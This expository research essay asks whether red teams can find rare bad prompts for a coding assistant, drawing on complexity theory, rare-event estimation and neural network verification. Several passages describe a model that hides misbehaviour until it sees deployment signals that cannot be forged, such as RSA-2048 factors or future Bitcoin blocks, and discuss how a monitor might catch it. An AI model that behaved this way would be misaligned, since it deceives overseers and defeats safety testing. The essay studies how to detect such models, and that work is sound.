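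In some groups used in cryptography, anyone can check a proposed answer to the Diffie–Hellman problem, but no one knows a practical way to compute it. A group is a set with an operation like multiplication, for example the remainders 1 to 12 after division by 13. The problem is to find g^(ab) given a starting element g and the powers g^a and g^b, but not a or b. In the example group, if g = 2, a = 4 and b = 5, the powers are 3 and 6, and the answer is 9. Trying every exponent works in a group this small, but would take far too long in one with 2^256 elements.

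In many groups, even recognising the right answer seems to be hard. But certain elliptic curve groups have an extra operation called a pairing, which combines two elements so that e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). To check a proposed answer h, we compare e(g^a, g^b) with e(g, h), which are equal exactly when h is g^(ab). The pairing's results lie in a different group, so we can use them to confirm the right answer, but they don't reveal it. Cryptographers call these gap Diffie–Hellman groups and have used them to build digital signatures that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

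In these groups, the "decision" problem that cryptographers call easy is checking whether a candidate is g^(ab), which is the judge's job in red-teaming. The value g^(ab) always exists. If an assistant misbehaved on it, a red team would have a perfect judge and know for certain that a bad prompt exists, but would still be unable to write it.

Finding an input can be harder than deciding whether one exists, even when deciding isn't easy. Bellare and Goldwasser discuss square roots modulo N, where y is a root of x if y² and x leave the same remainder when divided by N. Modulo 91, both 3 and 10 are roots of 9, since 10² = 91 + 9, and their difference, 7, is a factor of 91. Anyone with a generator of square roots could use this to factor N. They would square a random number and ask the generator for a root of the result. At least half the time, that root would differ from both the original number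 and its negative, and the difference between the root and the original number would share a factor with N. But nobody knows how to factor N with a detector that reports only whether a root exists.

The detector's owner can, however, use it to convince a sceptic that x has no root. The sceptic picks a random number r, tosses a coin, and sends either r² or x × r², reduced modulo N. If x has no root, x × r² has none either, while r² always has one, so the owner can tell which one the sceptic sent. If x has a root, both are random squares and the owner can only guess. Someone lying about x would have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

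Convincing the sceptic that a root does exist seems to take more than the detector. All the methods Bellare and Goldwasser knew for arbitrary N require the ability to factor N. When N has a fixed number of prime factors, they give a method that needs only the detector. The detector's owner can then prove that a root exists without being able to produce one.

### What theorists have proved

Factoring and every other problem described so far might turn out to be easy, so theorists have looked for broader assumptions under which some gap between deciding and finding must exist. Bellare and Goldwasser review this work and add the first theorem that covers every possible kind of witness.

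Several of the assumptions compare the time needed to find an answer with the time needed to check one. Deterministic time is the time an ordinary program needs to decide a question. Nondeterministic time is the time a program needs to confirm a "yes" when it already has a witness. P ≠ NP means that the two differ for polynomial time. The same question arises for exponential time (at most 2^(cn) steps for some constant c) and double-exponential time (at most 2^(c × 2^n) steps).

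| Theorem | Assumption | What must then exist |
|---|---|---|
| Valiant | Some problem whose "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs has no polynomial-time solution (P ≠ NP ∩ coNP) | A kind of witness that every instance has, but that an existence detector doesn't help to find |
| Borodin and Demers | The same | A kind of witness that a detector doesn't help to find, where deciding existence is also hard |
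| Selman | P ≠ NP | A kind of witness for which a detector for whole instances can't settle how a witness begins |
| Impagliazzo and Sudan, first result | Deterministic and nondeterministic exponential time differ | The same as for Borodin and Demers |
| Bellare and Goldwasser | Deterministic and nondeterministic double-exponential time differ | A problem in NP for which a detector doesn't help to find any kind of witness |
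| Impagliazzo and Sudan, second result | Some problem has quick proofs of "yes" but not of "no", where "quick" means exponential time (NE ≠ coNE) | The same as for Bellare and Goldwasser |

Factoring illustrates Valiant's theorem. The prime factorisation of N is a short proof of the answer to "does N have a factor below k?", whether that answer is yes or no. For any hard question with short proofs of both possible answers, we can define a witness as a proof of either answer. A witness always exists, so a detector always returns "yes" and is useless. Finding a witness reveals the answer to the hard question, so no efficient search can exist.

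Such a detector's task is trivial, but Borodin and Demers showed that a gap can remain between knowing that a bad input exists and finding one even when the task is hard.

Selman's theorem is about the token-by-token method, and the failure of that method doesn't prove that bad inputs are hard to find by other means. Suppose an assistant inserts a hole when the prompt is "0", and also when it is "1" followed by a solution to a certain formula. The prompt "0" is always bad, so the detector returns "yes". That answer doesn't help determine whether any bad prompt begins with "1", which depends on whether the formula has a solution. The method can therefore fail here, even though the team can simply submit "0".

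Bellare and Goldwasser's theorem follows from a counting argument similar to the one against finding a prompt with 30 answers. It uses problems with at most one "yes" instance for each of the lengths 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A polynomial-time search on an instance of length m can ask only about instances of length up to m^k, for some fixed k. The answers are uncertain for only about k × log2(m) of those instances, so a searcher without a detector can try all m^k possible combinations of answers and check whether any leads to a witness. If a detector made the search efficient, it would therefore also be efficient without one. These problems would then be easy, which would make deterministic and nondeterministic double-exponential time equal and contradict the theorem's assumption.

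### One kind of witness or every kind

Different kinds of witness can prove the same fact. The factor 7 proves that 91 is composite, and so does the number 2. If 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 64. For large composite numbers, trying a few small numbers in this remainder test usually proves that the number is composite, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors.

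Bellare and Goldwasser say that search reduces to decision for a problem if a detector helps find at least one kind of witness. By that standard, search reduces to decision for composite numbers. They proved that for at least one problem, a detector doesn't help find any kind of witness. This is stronger than the results of Valiant, Borodin and Demers, and Selman, which each concern one particular kind.

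The weaker claim matters more to a red team. The judge has already fixed the kind of witness, which is a prompt that makes the assistant insert a security hole. If the team can't find such a prompt, an easy proof of another kind helps it little. The team can't train on the remainder of 2^(N − 1) or run the assistant on it to see what the security hole looks like.

A developer who only has to convince a regulator that an assistant is unsafe can use any evidence the regulator can check, so only the stronger claim rules out success. For the RSA-2048 assistant, the assistant's code and a test showing that RSA-2048 is not prime would be enough.

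Neither claim can hold for an NP-complete problem, such as detecting bad prompts in arbitrary models, because an efficient way to decide whether a witness exists also gives an efficient way to find one, for every kind of witness. A gap between detecting bad prompts and finding them can therefore appear only when the detector covers a limited family of models.

### What has changed in 2025 and 2026

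None of the assumptions in the table has been proved, because each implies P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. Eisele mentions a proof by Claude, which Anthropic reported in November 2026, that separates VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP. That proof doesn't settle whether P ≠ NP. The theorems' conclusions may also hold even if their assumptions are false. Impagliazzo and Naor constructed a hypothetical world with an oracle in which Valiant's assumption is false but his conclusion is true.

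Beliefs about particular cryptographic problems have changed more. In November 2026, a review panel of cryptographers assessed Anthropic's new results on lattices, the regular grids of points used in much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum algorithm that, for large enough problems, solves some structured lattice problems much faster than researchers expected. At the sizes used in current standards, the algorithm is far slower than older attacks, and Anthropic reported no improvement for ordinary computers.

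Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA might be fine for now. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report that also points to elliptic curves, though one of the newspaper's sources said only a weaker version seemed to be affected. Gap Diffie–Hellman groups also come from elliptic curves, but there is no public information on whether the attack works on those curves.

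A cryptographic trigger is therefore hard to find only while the underlying problem stays hard. Once someone breaks a cryptographic system, both red teams and attackers can construct the triggers that depend on it.

### Could a trained model have such a trigger?

Every gap described above comes from cryptography, a problem that theorists built for the purpose, or a theorem about the worst case. A programmer can put a cryptographic trigger into a model, as with cryptographic backdoors, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a trigger. Training adjusts a model's weights according to its behaviour on the training inputs. The factors of RSA-2048 are not among those inputs, so training neither rewards nor penalises the model's response to them. A circuit that recognised those factors would also have to do arithmetic on numbers with hundreds of digits, which has little use in everyday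 tasks.

A capable model might choose such a signal deliberately. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a model that performs well in training but has some input on which it behaves unacceptably after deployment. To misbehave only when nobody is testing it, a model needs evidence that it has been deployed. A red team can fake most evidence, including news stories, customer emails and dates, but it can't forge a cryptographic signal that the model can check. The model would not need a special circuit for this. It could choose the signal while reasoning about a prompt, and a coding assistant could check a proposed factor with one line of code.

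RSA-2048 would be a poor choice of signal, since its factors may not appear for decades. Other signals that are hard to forge appear often. The Bitcoin network adds a block of transactions to its public record about every ten minutes, and each block takes an enormous amount of computation to produce. A model could wait for a long run of blocks that continues from the last one in its training data. A red team in 2026 can be fairly sure that the blocks of 2028 will exist, but it lacks the computing power to produce a convincing imitation. By the time the team can test the model with the real blocks, the model may already have seen them in deployment.

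A model that misbehaved only after seeing this proof would behave well in nearly every conversation, because few users include two years of Bitcoin blocks in a coding request. If the model also misbehaved on evidence that was convincing but fell short of proof, a red team could supply such evidence too. Checking the signal could also expose the model, because a monitor that reads its reasoning or commands might notice a coding assistant verifying Bitcoin blocks for no apparent reason.

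Most failures don't involve a model that conceals its bad behavior. An assistant that learned to write insecure code from its training examples will probably do so for many similar prompts, so a red team can often find such a prompt by random testing or by slightly changing one that almost works. Near misses don't help in this way when factoring RSA-2048, because a number that differs from a factor in one digit fails as completely as a random number.

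The theorems show that some problems have this gap if the assumptions hold, but not how often trained models have it. Some failures are too rare to turn up in random tests even though nobody designed them to be hard to find. For example, an assistant might insert a security hole only when a prompt combines three obscure software libraries, with no cryptography protecting that prompt. A red team could identify the libraries one at a time if it had a detector that could tell whether any bad prompt mentions a given library.

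## Does an estimate of how often a model fails help find the failures?

The coding assistant that inserts a security hole only when a prompt combines three obscure libraries would fail on one customer prompt in a billion if each library appeared in one prompt in a thousand, independently of the others. It would fail on one in a million prompts that mention one of the libraries, and on one in a thousand that mention two. A red team with a reliable probability estimator could find the libraries one at a time, as it would with an existence detector, by looking for those whose presence in a prompt makes the assistant fail far more often than average.

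The team could use the single figure of one in a billion only to estimate how long random testing would take. To find the failure, the team needs separate estimates for many restrictions.

### Counting solutions and sampling them

In 1986, Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that approximate counting and nearly uniform sampling are equivalent for self-reducible problems such as SAT, in which fixing one variable leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Anyone who can efficiently estimate how many solutions such a problem has can also efficiently draw one at random, with every solution almost equally likely, and vice versa. If all inputs are equally likely, the failure probability is the number of bad inputs divided by the total number of inputs, so the theorem links estimating that probability to generating bad inputs.

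The Alignment Research Center uses an example formula with five variables: (x1 or not x3 or x4) and (not x2 or x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x4 or x5). Of the 32 possible assignments, 20 satisfy it. To draw one of the 20 at random, we first count the solutions for each value of x1. If x1 is true, the first condition holds, and the other two conditions rule out two assignments each, which leaves 12 of 16. If x1 is false, the first condition also rules out the four assignments in which x3 is true and x4 is false, which leaves 8. We therefore set x1 to true with probability 12/20, or 60%.

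Suppose x1 comes out true. Six of the 12 remaining solutions have x2 true, so we toss a fair coin for x2. If x2 is also true, four of the six remaining solutions have x3 true. Two of those four have x4 true, and one of those two has x5 true. The chance of drawing the solution in which everything is true is 12/20 × 6/12 × 4/6 × 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/20. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so every solution has the same chance.

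Conversely, we can use a sampler to count the solutions. We draw many random solutions and find that about 60% have x1 true. We then draw only from those, find that half have x2 true, and continue until a single solution is left. Multiplying the fractions gives that solution's share of the total. If its share is 5%, there must be 20 solutions. This works even if solutions are so rare that testing random assignments would never find one.

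### When the counts are only estimates

For most large formulas, nobody knows how to count the solutions exactly. The simplest estimate in the Alignment Research Center's post treats the conditions as independent. A condition on three variables fails for one of their eight combinations, so it holds with probability 7/8. All three conditions then hold with probability (7/8)³, which gives about 21.4 solutions instead of the actual 20. The estimate is 12.25 with x1 true and about 9.2 with x1 false, so a sampler that relied on it would set x1 to true about 57% of the time. If it chose the other variables the same way, it would still always reach a solution of this formula, but one solution would come up 7.1% of the time and most of the others 4.8%.

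Small errors compound over a long prompt. If each estimate can be off by 1%, the probability of a particular result can be off by a factor of about 600 after the 320 yes-or-no choices that make up a 20-token prompt. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani handled this by computing how likely the sampler was to produce each solution, then discarding more of the ones it produces too often. This is efficient only if the errors are small compared with 1/n, where n is the number of choices.

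A red team needs only one bad prompt, so it can tolerate uneven sampling, but dead ends are a more serious problem. In the earlier formula (x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x3) and (not x1 or not x3), setting x1 to true is a dead end because x3 would then have to be both true and false. The independence estimate treats these two requirements as separate coin tosses, so it counts one solution with x1 true and two with x1 false. A sampler that used this estimate would reach the dead end a third of the time.

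An estimator that is always right to within a factor of two would avoid dead ends, because it would return zero exactly when there were no bad prompts. It would therefore also be an existence detector, so building one is at least as hard as building a detector. Conversely, a detector that can handle the random filters used for isolation can produce rough counts. Each filter keeps about half the prompts, so if the detector's answer changes from "yes" to "no" after about ten filters, there were roughly 1,000 bad prompts.

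Estimates that assume independence have no such guarantee. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) applies the assumption to sudoku, where each of 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes must contain every digit once. Treating the 27 rules as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids. Counting the ways to fill the boxes exactly, and assuming independence only for rows and columns, raises the estimate to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10^21. Since valid grids are easy to produce, an estimate far below one is no evidence that a search would fail.

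### Steering a language model with estimates

Real prompts aren't equally likely, so a generator for language models has to use probabilities instead of counts. It writes a prompt one token at a time. For each possible next token, it multiplies the token's ordinary probability by the estimated chance that a prompt continuing this way is bad. It then picks a token with probability proportional to that product.

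For example, suppose that 30% of customers' prompts begin with "Write" and one in ten billion of these is bad. Only 0.1% begin with "Parse", but one in ten million of these is bad. Multiplying the two rates gives 3 × 10^-11 for "Write" and 10^-10 for "Parse", so the generator begins with "Parse" more than three times as often as with "Write", although customers begin with "Parse" 300 times less often. If all the estimates were exact, the generator would produce only bad prompts, in the same proportions as customers send them.

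Researchers developed this technique to control what language models write. Wu and Hilton mention the "future discriminators" of Kevin Yang and Dan Klein (2021), classifiers that read an unfinished text and predict whether the finished text will have some property, such as a formal tone. The generator then favours tokens that raise the predicted probability. Training such a classifier requires examples of texts with the property, but a red team looking for its first failure has none.

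Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Stephen Zhao and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, extends many unfinished texts at once. As the texts grow, a learned "twist" function estimates how likely each one is to lead to the rare event, and the program copies the likelier texts and drops others. The program also gives each text a weight that corrects for the copying, so one run produces both examples of the rare event and an estimate of its probability.

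Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, without extra training, and periodically shift sampling toward the prefixes that seem more likely to reach the rare event. On safety-related tasks with small and large models, this was more efficient and reliable than direct sampling. Angell and colleagues fix a single query and sample answers from a second, unsafe model that produces harmful ones more readily, then correct for the difference between the two models. Their method finds rare harmful answers to a known prompt, but it doesn't find new prompts.

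### Wu and Hilton's experiment

The most direct comparison between estimating by search and estimating without it is Wu and Hilton's experiment on three small transformers, with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each model reads a short text and outputs the token it considers most likely to come next. An input was bad if the output was a chosen target token. The inputs came from eight distributions:

- strings of hexadecimal characters
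- capitalised Python names run together
- Python tokens ending in a colon
- Python tokens starting with "if"
- "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation
- English words
- Spanish words
- a pattern such as "A for American R for Return"

Within each distribution, Wu and Hilton drew every token independently of the others.

They ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs per distribution to measure how often it produced each token. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and gave each estimation method a budget of roughly 2^16 (65,536) model runs. Random testing would usually find no bad input within that budget.

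Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution that makes the target more likely. If the new distribution produces a bad input 1,000 times as often as the original would, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) calculates how much each token at each position raises the target's score on average, and makes the tokens that raise it more common. It handles positions separately, so it can overlook a target that appears only when, for example, the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations. It changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target score. Wu and Hilton adapted its steps from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding prompts that break a model's safety training.

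The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers on random inputs. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) records how far the target's score falls below the highest score and assumes these gaps follow a bell curve. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits the model's internal activity for each input into two parts, then recombines parts from different inputs.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The average losses were as follows.

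| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents random testing, which can't distinguish these probabilities. Both importance sampling methods beat both extrapolation methods on average at every model size. Results for individual distributions varied widely. On the 4-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 for the "A for American" pattern but 2.30 for the Python names. QLD did best in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish words on the 1-layer model. ITGIS did worse as the models grew, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens.

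Importance sampling works by finding bad inputs, so the best estimates in this experiment came from successful searches. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can serve as an estimator if one can calculate how much more often it produces each input than the original distribution does. A red team needs the reverse, a way to use an estimator to find bad inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* says that twisted sequential Monte Carlo may have beaten both winning methods, but the researchers didn't try it because they were more interested in extrapolation.

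When a search finds nothing, its estimate is zero, which the loss formula can't handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting this formula requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. They also note that searches often return zero for the rarest targets. Red teams most need help with those targets, and a zero there shows only that the search failed.

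### Estimates that come without an input

QLD can give a positive estimate even when no input in its sample is bad. It records the model's activity just before the output for 65,536 random inputs, and splits each record into a part along one direction that matters for the target and a remainder. If the two parts vary independently, any first part could occur with any remainder. The estimate is the fraction of these roughly 4.3 billion combinations that would produce the target.

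Suppose the target appears when the two parts add up to more than 10. One input has parts 7 and 1, and another has 2 and 6. Neither produces the target, but combining the 7 from the first with the 6 from the second would. QLD counts that combination even though no actual text produced it. A red team could study the two inputs, but the method doesn't show how to write a text that combines those parts, and there may not be one. If large values of one part never occur with large values of the other, the estimate is too high. Wu and Hilton found that QLD improved with a larger sample but levelled off while still performing worse than the search methods. They attributed this to QLD's assumption that the two parts are independent.

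Parulekar and Liu's own method, GA-AMLS, replaces this assumption with a more gradual search. It breaks a rare event into likelier steps, so a probability of one in a billion becomes the product of nine steps of one in ten. The method starts with a population of activity records, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and repeats until the records it keeps produce the target. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS had smaller errors than QLD on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and nearly tied with it on the 2-layer model. QLD, which tends to overestimate, did better when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty.

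Webb and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of stepwise search on image classifiers. They searched over the images themselves, so the survivors were bad inputs. GA-AMLS searches over internal activity, so its survivors may not correspond to any text.

### Why the estimate for a hash function gives no direction

Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. An input is bad if its hash equals one particular 256-bit value. Because hashes look random, the probability of a bad input is easy to estimate at about 2^-256, but nobody has a feasible way to find an input with a chosen hash.

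This is consistent with the theorem that counting leads to sampling, because the theorem requires accurate estimates for every restriction, and here the natural estimate is the same for every prefix. If inputs are 1,000 bits long, about 2^744 of them should be bad, spread almost evenly. About half begin with 0 and half with 1, so the estimate is accurate for both halves but gives no reason to prefer either.

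Once a search has fixed 744 bits, each prefix has about one bad continuation on average. By 800 bits, only about one prefix in 2^56 has any, so the search has to pick out those prefixes. The estimate doesn't help with this because it is still 2^-256 for every prefix. It was accurate earlier in the search, when every choice was equally good, but it is now wrong for nearly every prefix.

The estimate can still help a red team plan. If an assistant misbehaves whenever the hash of the prompt begins with 30 zero bits, about one prompt in a billion is bad. The team can expect to need about a billion attempts, and choosing prompts cleverly won't reduce that number.

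### The case for estimating without finding

The Alignment Research Center wants estimators that work when search fails. Its main concern is a model that behaves well unless its input looks like deployment. Even a model that is very good at recognising tests should occasionally mistake one for deployment, so it has a small chance of misbehaving during a test. A harmless model would almost never carry out a complicated catastrophe by accident. A rough estimate of the probability of catastrophic behaviour could therefore be enough to tell the two apart, even if no red team ever sees that behaviour.

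Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose the judge finds an output bad only if three conditions hold at once, and an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, all three hold with probability 10^-18. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million runs of the model, while observing all three together takes about 10^18. After the three million runs, the team would probably have an example of each condition but no example of all three together.

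The talk *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example of what such an analysis could reveal about the failures. In it, a model misbehaves once it believes that the year is 2032. A red team can't write convincing news from 2032, but it can randomise the details it doesn't know, such as the president's name, and hope that a few of the resulting documents would convince the model. An estimator might then find three neurons that respond to different details and cause the misbehaviour when all three are active.

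An audience member asked whether this would identify the risky part of the distribution. Hilton replied that it would implicitly, by describing that part as the inputs on which all three things happen, but that it might not give a specific input. A red team could use that description to look for text that activates each neuron. The description would help much more than a probability alone, but it would come from the analysis behind the estimate, not the estimate itself.

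One objection is that accurate estimation is NP-hard, and that even approximating the number of solutions to a 3-SAT formula is hard in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center replies that its estimates need only be "competitive with the AI system or the training process". Suppose a model misbehaves when its prompt solves a 3-SAT formula with C conditions. The average failure rate over all such formulas is exactly (7/8)^C, so that is a reasonable estimate for this one if someone chose it at random.

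The estimate would be badly wrong if training had selected a formula with unusually many solutions. But then the training process, which had limited computing power, must have had access to whatever set that formula apart. The center hopes to run a second process alongside training, starting with the estimate for a random network and revising it as training adds structure.

### Could this work for realistic behaviour?

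David Matolcsi, who spent a year working on the center's research, argues in *Low Probability Estimation* that good estimation of this kind looks "extremely hard, potentially impossible". He gives the example of sending ChatGPT ten random words from the dictionary and estimating the probability that it writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A huge number of unlikely stories could lead to that sentence, and Matolcsi sees no way to estimate their combined probability. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there.

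Search-based estimators might make some progress on this question by finding some of the stories, because one can steer a model towards a given sentence. The example is a stronger objection to estimates that rely only on the model's structure.

Matolcsi also doubts that the model contains enough information to estimate how often it fails. Suppose it misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 × 10^-12. But unkind prompts may be untrue more often than others, which would make the combination far more common. That correlation depends on the people who write prompts, so analyzing the model alone may not reveal it.

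The center answers that an estimate only has to reflect what the model or its training process "knows". Matolcsi reports that even after a year there, they couldn't explain what it means for a training process to know the probability of a strange sentence. If "knows" refers to a scheming model's own belief about how likely its signal is to appear, the task is to read out that one belief, and Matolcsi doesn't see how tracking distributions through the network would help.

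The choice of distribution is another problem. If a model fails only when a prompt contains a factor of RSA-2048, any distribution that a red team can sample from will give such prompts a negligible probability, so the estimated failure rate will be negligible too. Hilton suggests defining a distribution by a property, such as "inputs whose hash begins with many zeros", which an estimator might be able to analyse without producing an example. For the RSA-2048 assistant, the property could be "prompts that contain a factor". A red team could tell from the assistant's code that it fails on every such prompt, but would have to suspect that factoring was the trigger before choosing this property.

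### Estimates from the weights alone

Since 2025, the center has focused on a more precise goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. The center conjectures that every network has a short explanation of its structure, and that an estimator given this explanation can be as accurate as random sampling in the same computing time. The estimator may not rely on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, out of 2^n possible inputs, and the explanation gives no reason for this, the estimate of its average output should be 100/2^n, whereas ordinary sampling would give 1.

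In one version of the conjecture, a second program monitors the training and produces the explanation, using compute proportional to that used for training. This makes the phrase "competitive with the training process" more exact than it was when Matolcsi criticised it. However, the center still hasn't formally defined the kind of reasoning the estimator may use.

The main result so far is for networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input. They start with a bell-curve distribution of inputs and calculate how the averages, correlations and more complex statistics of the neurons' activity change from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best algorithms outperformed random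 sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation used, in some cases matching its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

The advantage was even larger for rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computation as N runs of sampling, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. With the computation for a million runs, that would mean estimating a failure rate of one in 100 million. These comparisons were with random sampling, not with searches like the ones that did best in Wu and Hilton's experiment.

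Random networks haven't learned anything, so these results don't answer Matolcsi's objection about realistic behaviour. The method relies on the network's activity staying close to a bell curve, and training can create specific, important departures from it. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* says that matching random sampling on a particular trained model with only 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough. The center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding a network's structure and using it in an estimate.

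If estimators of this kind worked on trained models, a red team could use them to search for bad inputs, even though the estimators never run the model. The Alignment Research Center proposes adjusting the input distribution to maximize the estimated failure probability, so that developers can train against it. A red team could instead move a bell-curve distribution towards regions with higher estimates and narrow it at each step, much as a token-by-token search extends a prefix. If the estimates stayed accurate, the distribution would close in on a bad input, which the judge could confirm. With the hash function, the estimate would be the same wherever the team moved the distribution, so it couldn't guide the search.

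## What does a proof of safety, or a failed proof, reveal about bad inputs?

A certificate of absence allows a red team to skip a whole set of prompts. If someone proves that no prompt beginning with "Write" makes the coding assistant insert a security hole, any bad prompt must begin with another word. Certificates can therefore guide a search, but only if the team can get them for many different sets. The team also has to decide what to conclude when a proof attempt fails.

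### Either a bad input or a certificate

A bad prompt is a short proof that an assistant is unsafe. If every safe assistant also had a short certificate that no bad prompt exists, the task of finding either a bad prompt or a certificate would always have a solution. It would therefore belong to TFNP, the class of search problems that Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1989.

The class coNP is the counterpart of NP for questions in which every "no" answer has a short proof. Under this assumption, "does this assistant have a bad prompt?" would belong to both classes. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP differ, in which case some formulas without a solution have no short proof of this.

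*The Complexity of the Parity Argument* (Papadimitriou, 1994) points out that NP would equal coNP if some problem in TFNP were as hard as every search problem in NP. To see why, suppose we could convert any formula into an assistant so that either a bad prompt or a certificate for the assistant would settle whether the formula has a solution. If a formula had no solution, the conversion together with that prompt or certificate would be a short proof of this. Every formula without a solution would therefore have a short proof, so NP would equal coNP.

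Programmers can turn any formula into an assistant, so some safe assistants probably have no short certificate of safety. But in a limited family of models, every safe member can have one.

Finding the certificate can be hard even in such a family. Consider assistants that insert a hole when the prompt is a factor of N between 2 and some limit k. The prime factorisation of N is a certificate for every safe assistant. But if a program could always quickly find either a bad prompt or a certificate, we could use it to find a factor of N by halving ranges, as with 91, and so break RSA encryption.

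### What certificates are worth to a red team

Suppose software can produce a certificate for every set of prompts that contains no bad prompt. If it reports failure, the set must contain a bad prompt. The software is therefore an existence detector that is right about every restriction, and the token-by-token search can use it to find a bad 20-token prompt in 320 queries.

A developer might instead supply one certificate for the whole assistant. The team can then stop searching, but the certificate doesn't help it find bad prompts for any other assistant. If the certificate covers only prompts under 200 words, the team should try longer ones, though it won't know which ones to pick.

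If a developer has no safety certificate for an assistant, a bad prompt may exist, or the assistant may be safe but nobody has proved it. The missing certificate is evidence of a bad prompt only if the developer's software would have found a certificate for a safe assistant.

Existing verifiers can attempt a proof for any region, but they often fail to prove that a safe region is safe. They are still usable in a search, because a verifier whose proofs are valid never rules out a region that contains a bad prompt. Failed proofs on safe regions are false alarms, which only waste time.

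The time wasted depends on how often the verifier fails to prove a safe set safe. Suppose there is one bad prompt, the team keeps halving every set it can't rule out, and the verifier fails on each safe set with probability q, independently each time. Each failure gives the team two more sets to check, so clearing a safe set takes 1 + 2q + (2q)² + … checks on average. If q is 40%, the sum is 5, and the whole search takes about 1,900 checks, compared with 640 if the verifier never fails. If q is 60%, each term is larger than the last, and clearing one large safe set could take more than 10^25 checks.

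In this simple model, the verifier has to succeed on more than half of the safe sets. Real verifiers usually do better on smaller regions, so a search can recover from many early failures.

### How a verifier bounds a network's output

Most research on verification concerns image classifiers and small control networks. In a typical task, the verifier tries to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. A bad input, which this field calls a counterexample, is an image within that distance that the network gets wrong.

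Many of these networks are built from ReLU neurons, where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying such networks is NP-complete.

To see why proving safety is so hard, we can turn a logical formula into a network, using 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition (x1 or not x3 or x4) becomes ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x3) − x4), which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. A network that adds up one such term per condition outputs 0 exactly when its input solves the formula. A few more neurons can exclude inputs between 0 and 1. Proving that the output is never 0 therefore means proving that the formula has no solution.

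Some verifiers can solve small cases of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers that included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas had solutions. Four of the 13 competing tools gave the right answer for all 100 networks.

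The simplest way to prove something about a whole region is to compute interval bounds. The verifier starts with the range of each input and works out the range of each neuron in turn. For example, suppose the network is f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so interval bounds show that f(x) is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because f(x) is the absolute value of x.

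Suppose we want to prove that the output stays below 1.5. The bound of 2 is too high to prove this. The output could reach 2 only if x were 1 for the first ReLU and −1 for the second. Since x cannot be both, the input implied by the failed proof does not exist.

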